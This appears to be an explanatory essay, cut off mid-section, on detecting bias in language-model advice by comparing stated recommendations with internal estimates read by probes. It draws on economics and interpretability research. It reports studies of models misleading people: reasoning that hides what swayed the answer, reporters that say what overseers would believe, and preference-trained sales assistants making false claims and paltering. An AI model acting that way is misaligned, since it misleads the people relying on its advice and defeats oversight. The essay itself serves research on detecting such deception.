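# Reading a language model's internal estimate to measure bias in its recommendations

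## The problem: advice that nobody can check

People now ask language models, which are computer programs that generate text, for advice on matters such as medical treatment and business contracts. The models' recommendations can be biased, meaning that they lean towards some answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Someone who knows the right answer can measure this bias directly, but people who ask for advice usually don't know it. Since about 2021, researchers have tried looking inside the model instead. A model computes many intermediate numbers while it works on a question, and researchers can sometimes use them to recover an estimate of the answer. Any difference between this internal estimate and the recommendation is a possible measure of bias.

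Suppose a manufacturer is about to sign a three-year contract with a supplier of metal castings. Nobody at the firm can judge the supplier's accounts, so the firm gives them to a language model, along with some news reports, and asks how likely the supplier is to default and whether to sign. The model puts the risk at 5% and recommends signing. Here the model is the adviser, and the firm is the principal, the party that relies on the advice.

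The request is realistic. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT played a credit-risk expert assessing unsecured personal loans, and its predictions of the loans' returns added information beyond a conventional machine-learning model's. A firm therefore has good reason to use a language model this way. But if the 5% is far too low and the language model's internal estimate is 20%, how would the firm find out?

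### Why the usual checks fall short

Philosophers call the human version of this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reviewed the evidence a layperson might use to decide which of two rival experts to trust, and thought that past track records might be the best evidence. He argued that a novice can score some answers he couldn't judge when they were given, because they become checkable later. For example, ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check.

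The firm can check in the same way whether the supplier defaults, but only after signing, and one outcome is very weak evidence about a probability. The supplier's survival would favour an estimate of 5% over an estimate of 20% by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The firm may never be able to check whether signing was the better choice, because it cannot see how the contract it turned down would have gone.

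A long record on many suppliers would help with the arithmetic, but it would not show what the adviser does on cases that nobody can score. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using cases where people are confident of the answer. A reporter will do well in this training if it translates the system's own picture of the vault into human terms, but also if it works out what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers on every training case and differ only where the camera misleads. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world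 and a human's. In the same way, an adviser could earn a spotless record on suppliers that the firm's own staff can assess either by reporting its estimate or by reporting whatever the staff would find believable.

The firm could ask a second model. What that is worth depends on how the two come to agree, and Goldman worked this out with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the supplier is safe, and write X(H) for "expert X believes H". Once the firm has heard X, learning that Y agrees multiplies its odds on H by

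$$\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\,H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\,\text{not-}H)}$$

If Y follows X blindly, the numerator and the denominator are both 1, so the odds don't change. The ratio is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not H is true. Goldman calls such an expert a "non-discriminating reflector".

Language models' mistakes overlap heavily, even though the models do not copy each other in this way. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better, on benchmark items with trusted labels, and measured the correlation between the judges' errors. A group of *n* judges with average error correlation ρ provides about as much statistical information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main group had ten judges (five open models, each with two styles of prompt) and a correlation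 of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Switching to another vendor's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found frontier models from different companies about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which makes them less useful as checks on one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of legal questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of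 the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Agreement among judges is still somewhat informative. The three frontier judges scored 93.3% by majority vote, slightly above their average. But Hossain and colleagues propose handling shared errors by estimating them on a small set of trusted examples, which the firm lacks.

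The firm is left with the adviser's own reasons. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" when a novice cannot assess its truth, and most of what an expert would say about a foundry's working capital is esoteric to this firm. He says a novice can still judge indirectly, since it is some sign of greater expertise if one expert keeps rebutting the other and is never rebutted in turn. But he warns that a quick, smooth delivery is weak evidence of expertise, because well-coached speakers have it too. Language models write smooth prose whether or not the content is good.

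Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text may leave out what influenced the recommendation. Researchers have tested this by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier results for two models from early 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. According to the review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason do better on such tests than other models but are still far from perfect.

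The experiment closest to the supplier case is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which tested a small model trained to forecast world events from news articles. Removing a single article from the prompt moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt. Adding a fabricated article led to far fewer omissions. The forecast shifted and the reasoning cited the fabricated article on 81% of questions, while the forecast shifted without any mention of it on only 2.5%. A larger model from the same family still gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions when made to skip its reasoning, which suggests that much of the written argument comes after the conclusion.

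The firm could at least ask a human consultant who pays their commission. Knowing this is useful. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A model's leanings come from its training, and nobody discloses them in a declaration of interests.

A model differs from the consultant in two helpful ways. First, engineers can record its internal states in full while it works on the question, and can run the question again with one detail changed. The recordings give the firm evidence separate from the advice, although in practice the developer is often the only party with the necessary access. Second, engineers can retrain the model to change its dispositions. This could correct a bias, but it may also change the internal signal along with the advice.

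### What there is to record

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list using the tokens that came before. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that appears in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), has 34 layers with 2,560 numbers at each, or about 87,000 numbers per token.

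After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the firm asks for a yes or no on whether the supplier will default, and "Yes" scores 1.4 while "No" scores 2.1. The "Yes" score minus the "No" score, −0.7, is the logit margin, and it corresponds to odds of about two to one against default.

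A language model can write something false without being biased, because it writes one token at a time and a natural opening can be hard to finish truthfully. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest", which GPT-4 finished with a false claim about dwarf planets.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The raters see only the answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) notes that such ratings reward fluent, confident and agreeable answers, while the process does not directly supervise the model's internal states. If raters are no better than the firm at reading a balance sheet, post-training may push the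 stated 5% towards whatever pleases them and leave a less welcome estimate intact in the internal states. Researchers who read internal estimates hope that this happens, but it needs testing in each case.

Researchers usually read a model's internal estimate with a probe, a small classifier or regression that they fit to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model.

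Researchers judge probes and answers by a few standard measures. All of them require cases with known outcomes, which researchers take from benchmarks and past events.

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If two suppliers that defaulted had scores of 60% and 30%, and two that survived had 40% and 10%, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.
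- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false cases. If 10 of 100 suppliers default, a model that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.
- Calibration error is the average distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, over groups of similar forecasts. If 15 of 100 suppliers rated at 5% default, and 30 of 100 rated at 30%, the distances are 10 points and 0, and the calibration error is 0.05.

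A model's confidence can rank its forecasts well and still be poorly calibrated. When the forecasting model of Sarfati and colleagues stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on its activations. But both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones.

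### Where the idea came from

The proposal to compare a model's statements with its internal estimates goes back to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a report mainly about standards for what AI systems may assert. The report calls a system truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it states only what it believes. It lists several research directions, including "a lie detector for AI", which would test honesty by looking for a mismatch between a system's statements and its beliefs.

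Evans and colleagues did not want honesty to be the only standard. They were unsure in what sense the systems of the time had beliefs, and they saw a loophole they called "strategic delusion". If training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, and a lie detector would then find nothing wrong. A truthfulness standard has no such loophole, but enforcing it requires someone who knows the truth, and they expected this to get harder. They compared future human evaluators to a hunter-gatherer who has to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They suggested, among other things, a panel of AI evaluators from different developers, whose separate biases would largely cancel out if they were independent. Error correlations measured since then make that independence doubtful, which makes the lie detector more interesting.

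*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first attempts to build something like a lie detector. Its method searched a model's activations for a pattern that assigned opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, without using labels for which statements were true. Averaged over five models, the method answered yes-or-no questions with 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their tendency to favour one option. Its accuracy under misleading prompts mattered more for lie detection. When the prompt included a series of wrongly answered examples, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the internal reading did not fall (82.1% without the examples, 83.8% with them).

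Azaria and Mitchell instead used statements labeled true or false. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained a classifier on a language model's activations for five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Asking a model directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples, was little better than guessing.

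Later work found limits to these results. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reported that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements, as Azaria and Mitchell's was, fails on negated ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concluded that internal representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. Readable activations also may not explain what a model does. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that read activations and asked it to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than by reading the transcript alone, although all three had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted behaviours. The tools' output usually described both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other.

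Researchers already make this comparison. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate an agent's beliefs about where it is in a grid world, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. It then compares those estimates with what the agent does. It also asks the agent directly about the same facts, but leaves the answers out of the calculation.

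## Bias as the difference between estimate and recommendation

Suppose that a probe, or some other method, gives researchers a usable reading of a model's internal estimate. They can then split the error in the model's advice into two parts. Write *s* for the stated value, *m* for the internal estimate and *t* for the truth:

$$s - t = (s - m) + (m - t)$$

The first bracket is the reporting gap, the amount by which the model's statement differs from its own estimate. The second is the belief error, the amount by which the estimate differs from the truth. The equation always holds because *m* cancels. It is useful because the reporting gap does not contain *t*, so a firm that cannot find out the right answer could still calculate the gap.

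Suppose the manufacturer asks how likely the supplier's first delivery is to arrive on time. The adviser says 70%, but its internal estimate is 55%. A single delivery is either on time or late, so we judge both figures against the rate for comparable deliveries, which is 60%. The advice is 10 points too high, the sum of a reporting gap of +15 points (70 − 55) and a belief error of −5 points (55 − 60). If the adviser had stated its internal estimate, its answer would have been 5 points too low.

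If the first two numbers were each 10 points lower, the adviser's stated figure would be 60% and its internal estimate 45%. The reporting gap would still be +15, but the belief error would be −15, so the two would cancel and the advice would be exactly right. Removing the gap would then make the advice 15 points too low. In general, removing an upward gap improves the advice unless the internal estimate is too low by at least half the gap.

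Errors could cancel like this in practice. If a model's estimates ran low, and the people rating its answers knew roughly how often deliveries arrive on time, post-training could correct the model's statements without changing its estimates. Evans and colleagues described a more worrying case, "strategic delusion", in which training distorts the estimate itself. The reporting gap is then zero, and all of the bias is in the belief error.

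The subtraction also needs a common scale. In the earlier example, the adviser stated a 5% risk of default against an internal estimate of 20%. That gap is also 15 points, but it is much larger in odds. Going from 20% to 5% divides the odds by 4.75, while going from 55% to 70% multiplies them by only 1.9. The decomposition works equally well in log-odds, the scale of the logit margin, but which of two gaps is larger can depend on the scale used.

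The gap on a single question may be mostly measurement noise. If readings scatter by about 20 points around the right value, a gap of 15 on one question means little, but an average gap of 15 over 100 questions is uncertain by only about 2 points. Averaging does not help if the method always reads too low, because every answer will then seem to overstate.

### From a probability to a recommendation

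Often the firm will not get a number at all. It will get "sign" or "don't sign", and that depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose that acting brings a gain *g* if things go well and a loss *c* if they go badly, and that things go well with probability *p*. Acting beats doing nothing when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Suppose the contract saves the firm $100,000 if the supplier survives, and a default halfway through costs it $900,000 in halted production. The firm should sign only if the supplier's chance of survival is above 90%. The adviser's stated risk of 5% means a 95% chance of survival, which makes signing worth $50,000 on average. Its internal estimate of 20% means an 80% chance, at which signing loses $100,000 on average. The reporting gap would therefore lead the firm to sign when, by the adviser's internal estimate,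 it should not. If a default cost only $300,000, the threshold would be 75%. Signing would be right under either estimate, so the same gap would not change the decision.

The threshold can also make an honest adviser look biased. Suppose the adviser's internal estimate of survival is 80% and it recommends signing without giving a number. It may have assumed that another foundry could take over within a week, so that a default would cost the client only $300,000. The recommendation is sound on that assumption, but if the client actually stands to lose $900,000, the adviser will seem to favour the supplier. In that case the adviser misjudged the client's costs without giving any weight to the supplier's interests.

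A model's recommendations alone cannot show whether its beliefs or its preferences produced them. Economists have a formal version of this problem, in which an agent decides what to put effort into finding out before it acts. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimally Biased Expertise* that, in their model, an outsider who sees only how often the agent chooses each action cannot work out both its beliefs and its preferences. This is because unusual beliefs and unusual preferences can lead to exactly the same choices.

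With readings of the model's internal estimates for many suppliers, the firm could look for the estimated probability of no default at which the recommendation flips. A model that recommends signing with every supplier above 75% and none below is acting as if a default costs three times what the contract saves, when the firm's true ratio is nine. The firm could then put its real costs in the prompt and see whether the threshold moves to 90%. If it stays at 75%, missing cost information is no longer a good explanation, although the model might still be using the figures badly.

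Some researchers instead infer a model's estimates from its actions. *Pander Score* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to defer to the user, on a continuous scale. For each proposition, two language models each write 16 prompts that sound like ordinary requests. The prompts are meant to draw detectably different responses from a model that assigns the proposition a probability of 25% and one that assigns it 75%, for instance in what the model recommends or how cautious it sounds. This captures small changes of opinion that a yes-or-no question would miss. But a model's caution also depends on how harmful it expects a mistake to be, so caution due to high stakes may be misread as doubt about the proposition.

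### Shift, indifference and inversion

An average reporting gap doesn't show how the gap varies from case to case. The table lists four suppliers, the adviser's internal estimate of how likely each is to deliver on time, and three sets of statements the adviser might make.

| Supplier | Internal estimate | Constant shift | Indifference | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 75% | 90% |
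| B | 45% | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| D | 75% | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Average | 52.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Correlation with estimate | | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The average gap is +15 points in all three columns, but the firm picks a different supplier in each. With a constant shift, it picks D, the best supplier by the internal estimate, and it can recover every estimate by subtracting 15. Under indifference, the statements have no linear relation to the estimates, and the firm picks C. Under inversion, it picks A, the worst of the four. An inverted adviser is the most dangerous one to trust, but a firm that knew about the inversion could reverse the ranking and pick D.

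Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, designed a measure for indifference. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index uses two quantities for each statement: the model's belief *p* that the statement is true, between 0 and 1, and its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

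$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claimed were true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claimed were false, σ_p is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements claimed as true. The quantity *r* is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. An index near 0 means that they are closely tied, and the sign of *r* then separates sincerity (positive) from systematic lying (negative).

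However, a sincere model scores 0 only if its beliefs take just two values, one for everything it affirms and another for everything it denies. Claims take only two values, so the correlation cannot otherwise be perfect. For example, a model might have beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and affirm whatever it believes above 0.5. Its average belief is 0.75 for what it affirms and 0.25 for what it denies, and the standard deviation of all its beliefs is 0.289. This gives an *r* of 0.87 and an index of 0.13, even though the model's beliefs completely determine its claims.

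Moving the threshold raises the index further. The index would be 0.48 if the same model affirmed only claims with an internal estimate above 0.9, and also if it affirmed every claim with an estimate above 0.1. The first threshold is very strict and the second is very lax, but with either one, the model's affirmations still depend on its estimates.

The index also doesn't measure the size of a shift, because adding a constant to every belief leaves a correlation unchanged. If a model affirms statements it considers 30% likely to be true and denies those it considers 10% likely, its index is exactly 0 with a positive *r*, which counts as perfect sincerity. But by the model's own estimate, each statement it affirms is probably false. The reporting gap is the better measure for an adviser that adds 15 points to every forecast. The index is more useful when large gaps in opposite directions cancel,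 leaving a small average gap.

### The marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues tested how training on human preferences affects a sales assistant. In their simulated shop, a customer asks for a particular feature and chooses between three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of the products' features. For the cheapest product, the experimenters varied whether the table listed the requested feature as present, absent or unspecified, which turned 1,200 scenarios into 3,600. The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small open models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024, each tested before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model judged what the assistant had claimed about the feature.

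The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

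After training, false or unsupported claims became the usual response in both models. Customer satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues concluded that the training had mainly made the models' claims less faithful to their internal estimates, rather than making their estimates of the products less accurate.

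The rise in false claims is large, and establishing it requires no theory of belief, because the experimenters wrote the product tables and so knew which claims were false. The diagnosis of indifference is less certain. If beliefs were evenly spread, lowering the threshold for making a claim from 0.5 to 0.1 would alone raise the index by about 0.35, more than the observed increase. The trained models did make many more claims at low levels of belief, as would be expected if their threshold had fallen. After training, Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature more often when the product had it than when it did not, by 30 percentage points, down from 76 before training. Some of the change is therefore a greater tendency to say "yes", which psychologists call a criterion shift, and some may be a real loss of connection between belief and claim.

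The experimenters measured the model's "belief" by asking it a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature, and taking the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. They did not read activations. The only options were yes and no, even where the table did not specify the feature. This method measures the model's answer in a different setting, and training that changes one kind of answer may change the other. Liang and colleagues list as a limitation that such probabilities may not fully capture the model's uncertainty.

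Their results for larger models are harder to interpret. On a second benchmark, in which models play assistants such as financial advisers and car salespeople, they report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, close to complete indifference. But the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87. This test also used only scenarios with a known drawback, such as a fund's high risks. If a model recognises the drawback nearly every time, its beliefs hardly vary, so any correlation with them is mostly noise.

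Some of the harm came from advice with no false statement in it. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Two of the products had one. The third was the cheapest, but the table did not specify its filter. Before training, Llama-3-8b named the two suitable products and pointed to the less expensive one. After training, it recommended the third as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". Liang and colleagues call this paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. They estimated how much each form of misleading language reduced the value of what customers chose. The estimated reduction from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making it the most harmful form after training. Comparing single factual claims with internal estimates would reveal little wrong with the vacuum cleaner advice, so the measurement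 also has to cover what the adviser recommends.

Another way to get the estimate is to ask the model for it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) prompts a model to give a factually incorrect answer, and one version of the prompt also tells it to express as much certainty as possible. The model then rates its commitment to the answer and, separately, the probability that the answer is true, regardless of how persuasive it is. The difference between these self-reported ratings is a reporting gap. Asking is reasonable when the experimenter has openly requested a falsehood, since the model has no evident reason to hide that the answer is false. But an adviser with a reason to misreport its commitment may have the same reason to misreport the probability.

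### Why the messages alone do not reveal the estimate

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a precise account of how much an interested adviser's words can convey, and its simplest version fits the manufacturer well. Suppose the firm has to decide what share of its castings, between 0 and 1, to order from the supplier. The adviser knows the share θ that would be best for the firm, while the firm knows only that every value is equally likely. The adviser would like the firm to order a little more, θ + *b*, and the firm knows the bias *b*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual order and the one it prefers. What the adviser says affects these losses only through the order, and nobody can verify it.

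Exact reports cannot be credible in this setting. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and θ is 0.40. If the firm took reports at face value, the adviser would say 0.45. If the firm learned to subtract 0.05, the adviser would say 0.50, and each further correction would lead to a higher report. The adviser can still credibly make a vague statement that places θ in some interval, such as "a small share" or "a large share". The firm then orders the midpoint of that interval.

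The intervals have to satisfy one condition. An adviser whose θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or advisers near the boundary would switch. The adviser's preferred order, *b* above the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one has length ℓ′, the point halfway between the midpoints is (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 above the boundary. So ℓ′ − ℓ = 4*b*, and each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* intervals, the lengths add up to *N* times the shortest one plus 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and the total must be 1. The shortest interval has a positive length only if

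$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

The maximum number of usable messages is the largest *N* that satisfies this condition. At *b* = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the limit is three. The three messages cover the intervals from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. An adviser that thinks the firm should order half its castings from this supplier therefore sends the same message as one that thinks the firm should order all of them. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no message carries any information.

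Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds. Three is only a maximum, because there is always an equilibrium in which the firm ignores the adviser.

Vague advice still reduces the firm's error. The formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) give an average squared error of 0.0159 with three messages, compared with 0.0833 with no advice. But the firm cannot recover the adviser's estimate, even though it knows the exact size and direction of the bias. Subtracting the bias would work if the adviser added 15 points out of habit, but it fails when the adviser takes the subtraction into account.

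Which of these a language model resembles is an open question. A deployed model with fixed weights does not adapt to one firm's habit of discounting its forecasts. But if users discount confident answers and then rate even more confident ones more highly, a developer that keeps training new versions on those ratings could produce a similar adaptation. Reading activations avoids this problem to the extent that activations are not chosen for their effect on the reader. That could change if developers trained models on the readings.

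### What a known bias is good for

A firm that knows the bias can do better by letting the adviser place the order, subject to a cap, than by listening to the advice and discounting it. Jain and Roy give the classical result for the same model. For a bias *b* below 0.5, the best rule that the firm can commit to is to allow any order up to 1 − *b*. With *b* = 0.05, the cap is 0.95. For any θ up to 0.90, the adviser orders 0.05 too much. Above that it orders 0.95, which is never more than 0.05 from the right amount. The average squared error is 0.0023, about a seventh of the error under the best three-message conversation. At this level of bias, passing the advice through a neutral mediator would barely improve on that conversation, with an average squared error of 0.0158. At a bias of 0.5 or more, the firm should ignore the adviser and order 0.5.

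The rule depends on the firm keeping its word. When the adviser orders 0.55, the firm can infer that the right amount is 0.50 and will be tempted to change the order. If the firm did that regularly, the adviser would start to order more, and they would be back to vague messages.

An internal reading could supply the value of *b*. If the model's internal estimate of the best share is 0.50 and it orders 0.55 when free to choose, the bias is the difference, 0.05. This measurement will be uncertain, and a firm entering a new market may not know which values of θ are likely either. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss when the principal has no idea how likely each state is. Among rules that involve no randomness, the best one gives the adviser complete freedom if the bias is at most 0.5 and none if it is larger.

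A random rule does better when the bias is large. It always allows one default action, always forbids a range just above it, and sometimes allows an interval of higher actions with randomly drawn endpoints. The forbidden range stops the adviser from nudging every decision upwards, because the adviser must either accept the default or jump well above it. At a bias of 0.5, the default is about 0.41, the adviser may not choose anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and the worst-case squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. At a bias of 0.05, the improvement is negligible. He and colleagues also show that the rule remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, which is probably the most that a noisy reading could provide.

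The other option is to pay to reduce the bias. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) models an agent that takes an action only when its belief passes a cutoff, and a principal that can move the cutoff at a cost, through measures such as training or internal controls. Suppose a firm should turn down any supplier with a default risk of 10% or more, but its adviser recommends this only at 30% or more. If the risk is 5% or 40%, the adviser already gives the right recommendation, and the firm should spend nothing. If the risk is 20%, the firm should either leave the adviser alone or pay just enough to lower the cutoff to 20%. Lowering it to 10% would cost more and lead to the same recommendation.

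This policy requires the principal to know the belief before it decides what to spend. Ozbek shows that choosing the level of correction case by case is always at least as good as fixing one level in advance. Retraining a language model is closer to fixing one level, since it makes the same change for every client and every question. Reading the internal estimate in each case would allow something closer to case-by-case correction. The firm could pay for a human review only where the estimate falls between the firm's threshold and the adviser's.

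Better information can make correcting bias more or less worthwhile. Ozbek finds that information and correction are substitutes when correction takes few resources and works across most beliefs, because the principal can then get good decisions without detailed evidence. They are complements when the agent would not act on the evidence without correction. For example, a firm might pay for a thorough audit of the supplier and gain nothing from it if the adviser would recommend signing regardless of what the audit found.

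A principal is sometimes better off with an adviser who differs from them, even when removing the difference would be free. Ilinov and colleagues study advisers who must gather evidence at their own cost. In their simplest example there are two policies, and choosing the right one is worth 1 to everybody. An adviser who already gives one policy an 80% chance of being right will investigate only if that costs less than 0.2, while an undecided adviser will investigate at any cost below 0.5. In their fuller model, a principal who leans towards one action does best with an adviser who leans the same way but less strongly. That adviser's recommendations will sometimes differ from what the principal would have chosen on the same evidence, but the benefit of the extra investigation outweighs this.

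## What counts as a model's own estimate

The reporting gap is only worth calculating if *m* is the model's own estimate. A probe turns any set of activations into a number, even if the model has no estimate. If the probe gives 20% for the manufacturer's supplier and the adviser reports 5%, the adviser may be biasing its advice, or the 20% may be an artefact of how researchers fitted the probe.

Economists can learn a person's estimate by paying for accuracy. Under one such rule, a forecaster who puts the risk of default at *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the supplier defaults and 1 − *x*² dollars if it survives. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% expects to earn 84 cents by saying so and about 82 cents by saying 5%. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it.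 They suggest looking inside the model instead, and they set out four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

### The four conditions

Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Beliefs can explain why a model performs well only if most of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter would start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. For the supplier, researchers could start with past companies whose accounts clearly showed whether they were failing or healthy, and check that the probe separates the two groups.

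A probe can pass this test for the wrong reason, because other properties correlate with truth on settled questions. A true statement is usually also easy to verify online and accepted by most people in the West. With suppliers, the probe might have picked out the companies with gloomy press coverage. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a real example, since it fails on negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein found that adding negated sentences cut accuracy on common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

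Coherence means that the values fit together. If the probe reads 20% for a default within three years, it should read about 80% for no default in that period, and no more than 20% for a default within the first year. The reading should also stay the same if "insolvency" replaces "failure to pay creditors" in the question, assuming the two mean the same thing in context. These checks are attractive because they can be run without knowing whether the supplier defaulted. But a probe could pass them while tracking something other than the model's estimate, such as the beliefs of the supplier's bank, as long as those are consistent.

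Uniformity means that the same decoding works across subjects. The firm needs this because researchers can fit a probe only on companies with known outcomes, and the firm will apply it to a company whose outcome is unknown. If a high reading means high risk among steelmakers but low risk among foundries, interpreting foundries' readings like steelmakers' will make risky foundries look safe. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against uniformity from experiments by Marks and Tegmark, in which the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences. They call the condition pragmatic. A model might track risk differently in every industry and still have estimates, but they would be very hard to read.

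Use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to write, as a person relies on a belief. In one of their examples, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief. The equivalent test here is to raise the model's internal estimate of the probability of default from 20% to 60% and see whether its advice becomes more cautious.

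Bias complicates this last test. An adviser that always takes 15 points off its estimate will state a higher risk after the intervention, but one that always recommends this supplier will keep saying 5%, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it had no estimate. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, although the two will say different things. An adviser that understates the risk may still use its estimate elsewhere, for instance when the firm asks it to draft payment terms or suggest how many spare castings to keep. Researchers should therefore check whether the estimate affects several kinds of output, not only the suspect recommendation.

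### Information that the model doesn't use

Activations contain much information that does not affect the model's answer. Suppose researchers fit a probe on 120 past suppliers, 60 foundries and 60 haulage companies. Twelve foundries and three haulage companies defaulted. The activations will almost certainly encode each company's industry, because the word is in the prompt and the model needs it to write sensible sentences. A probe that detects only the industry will give a default probability of 20% for every foundry and 5% for every haulage company. On these suppliers, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

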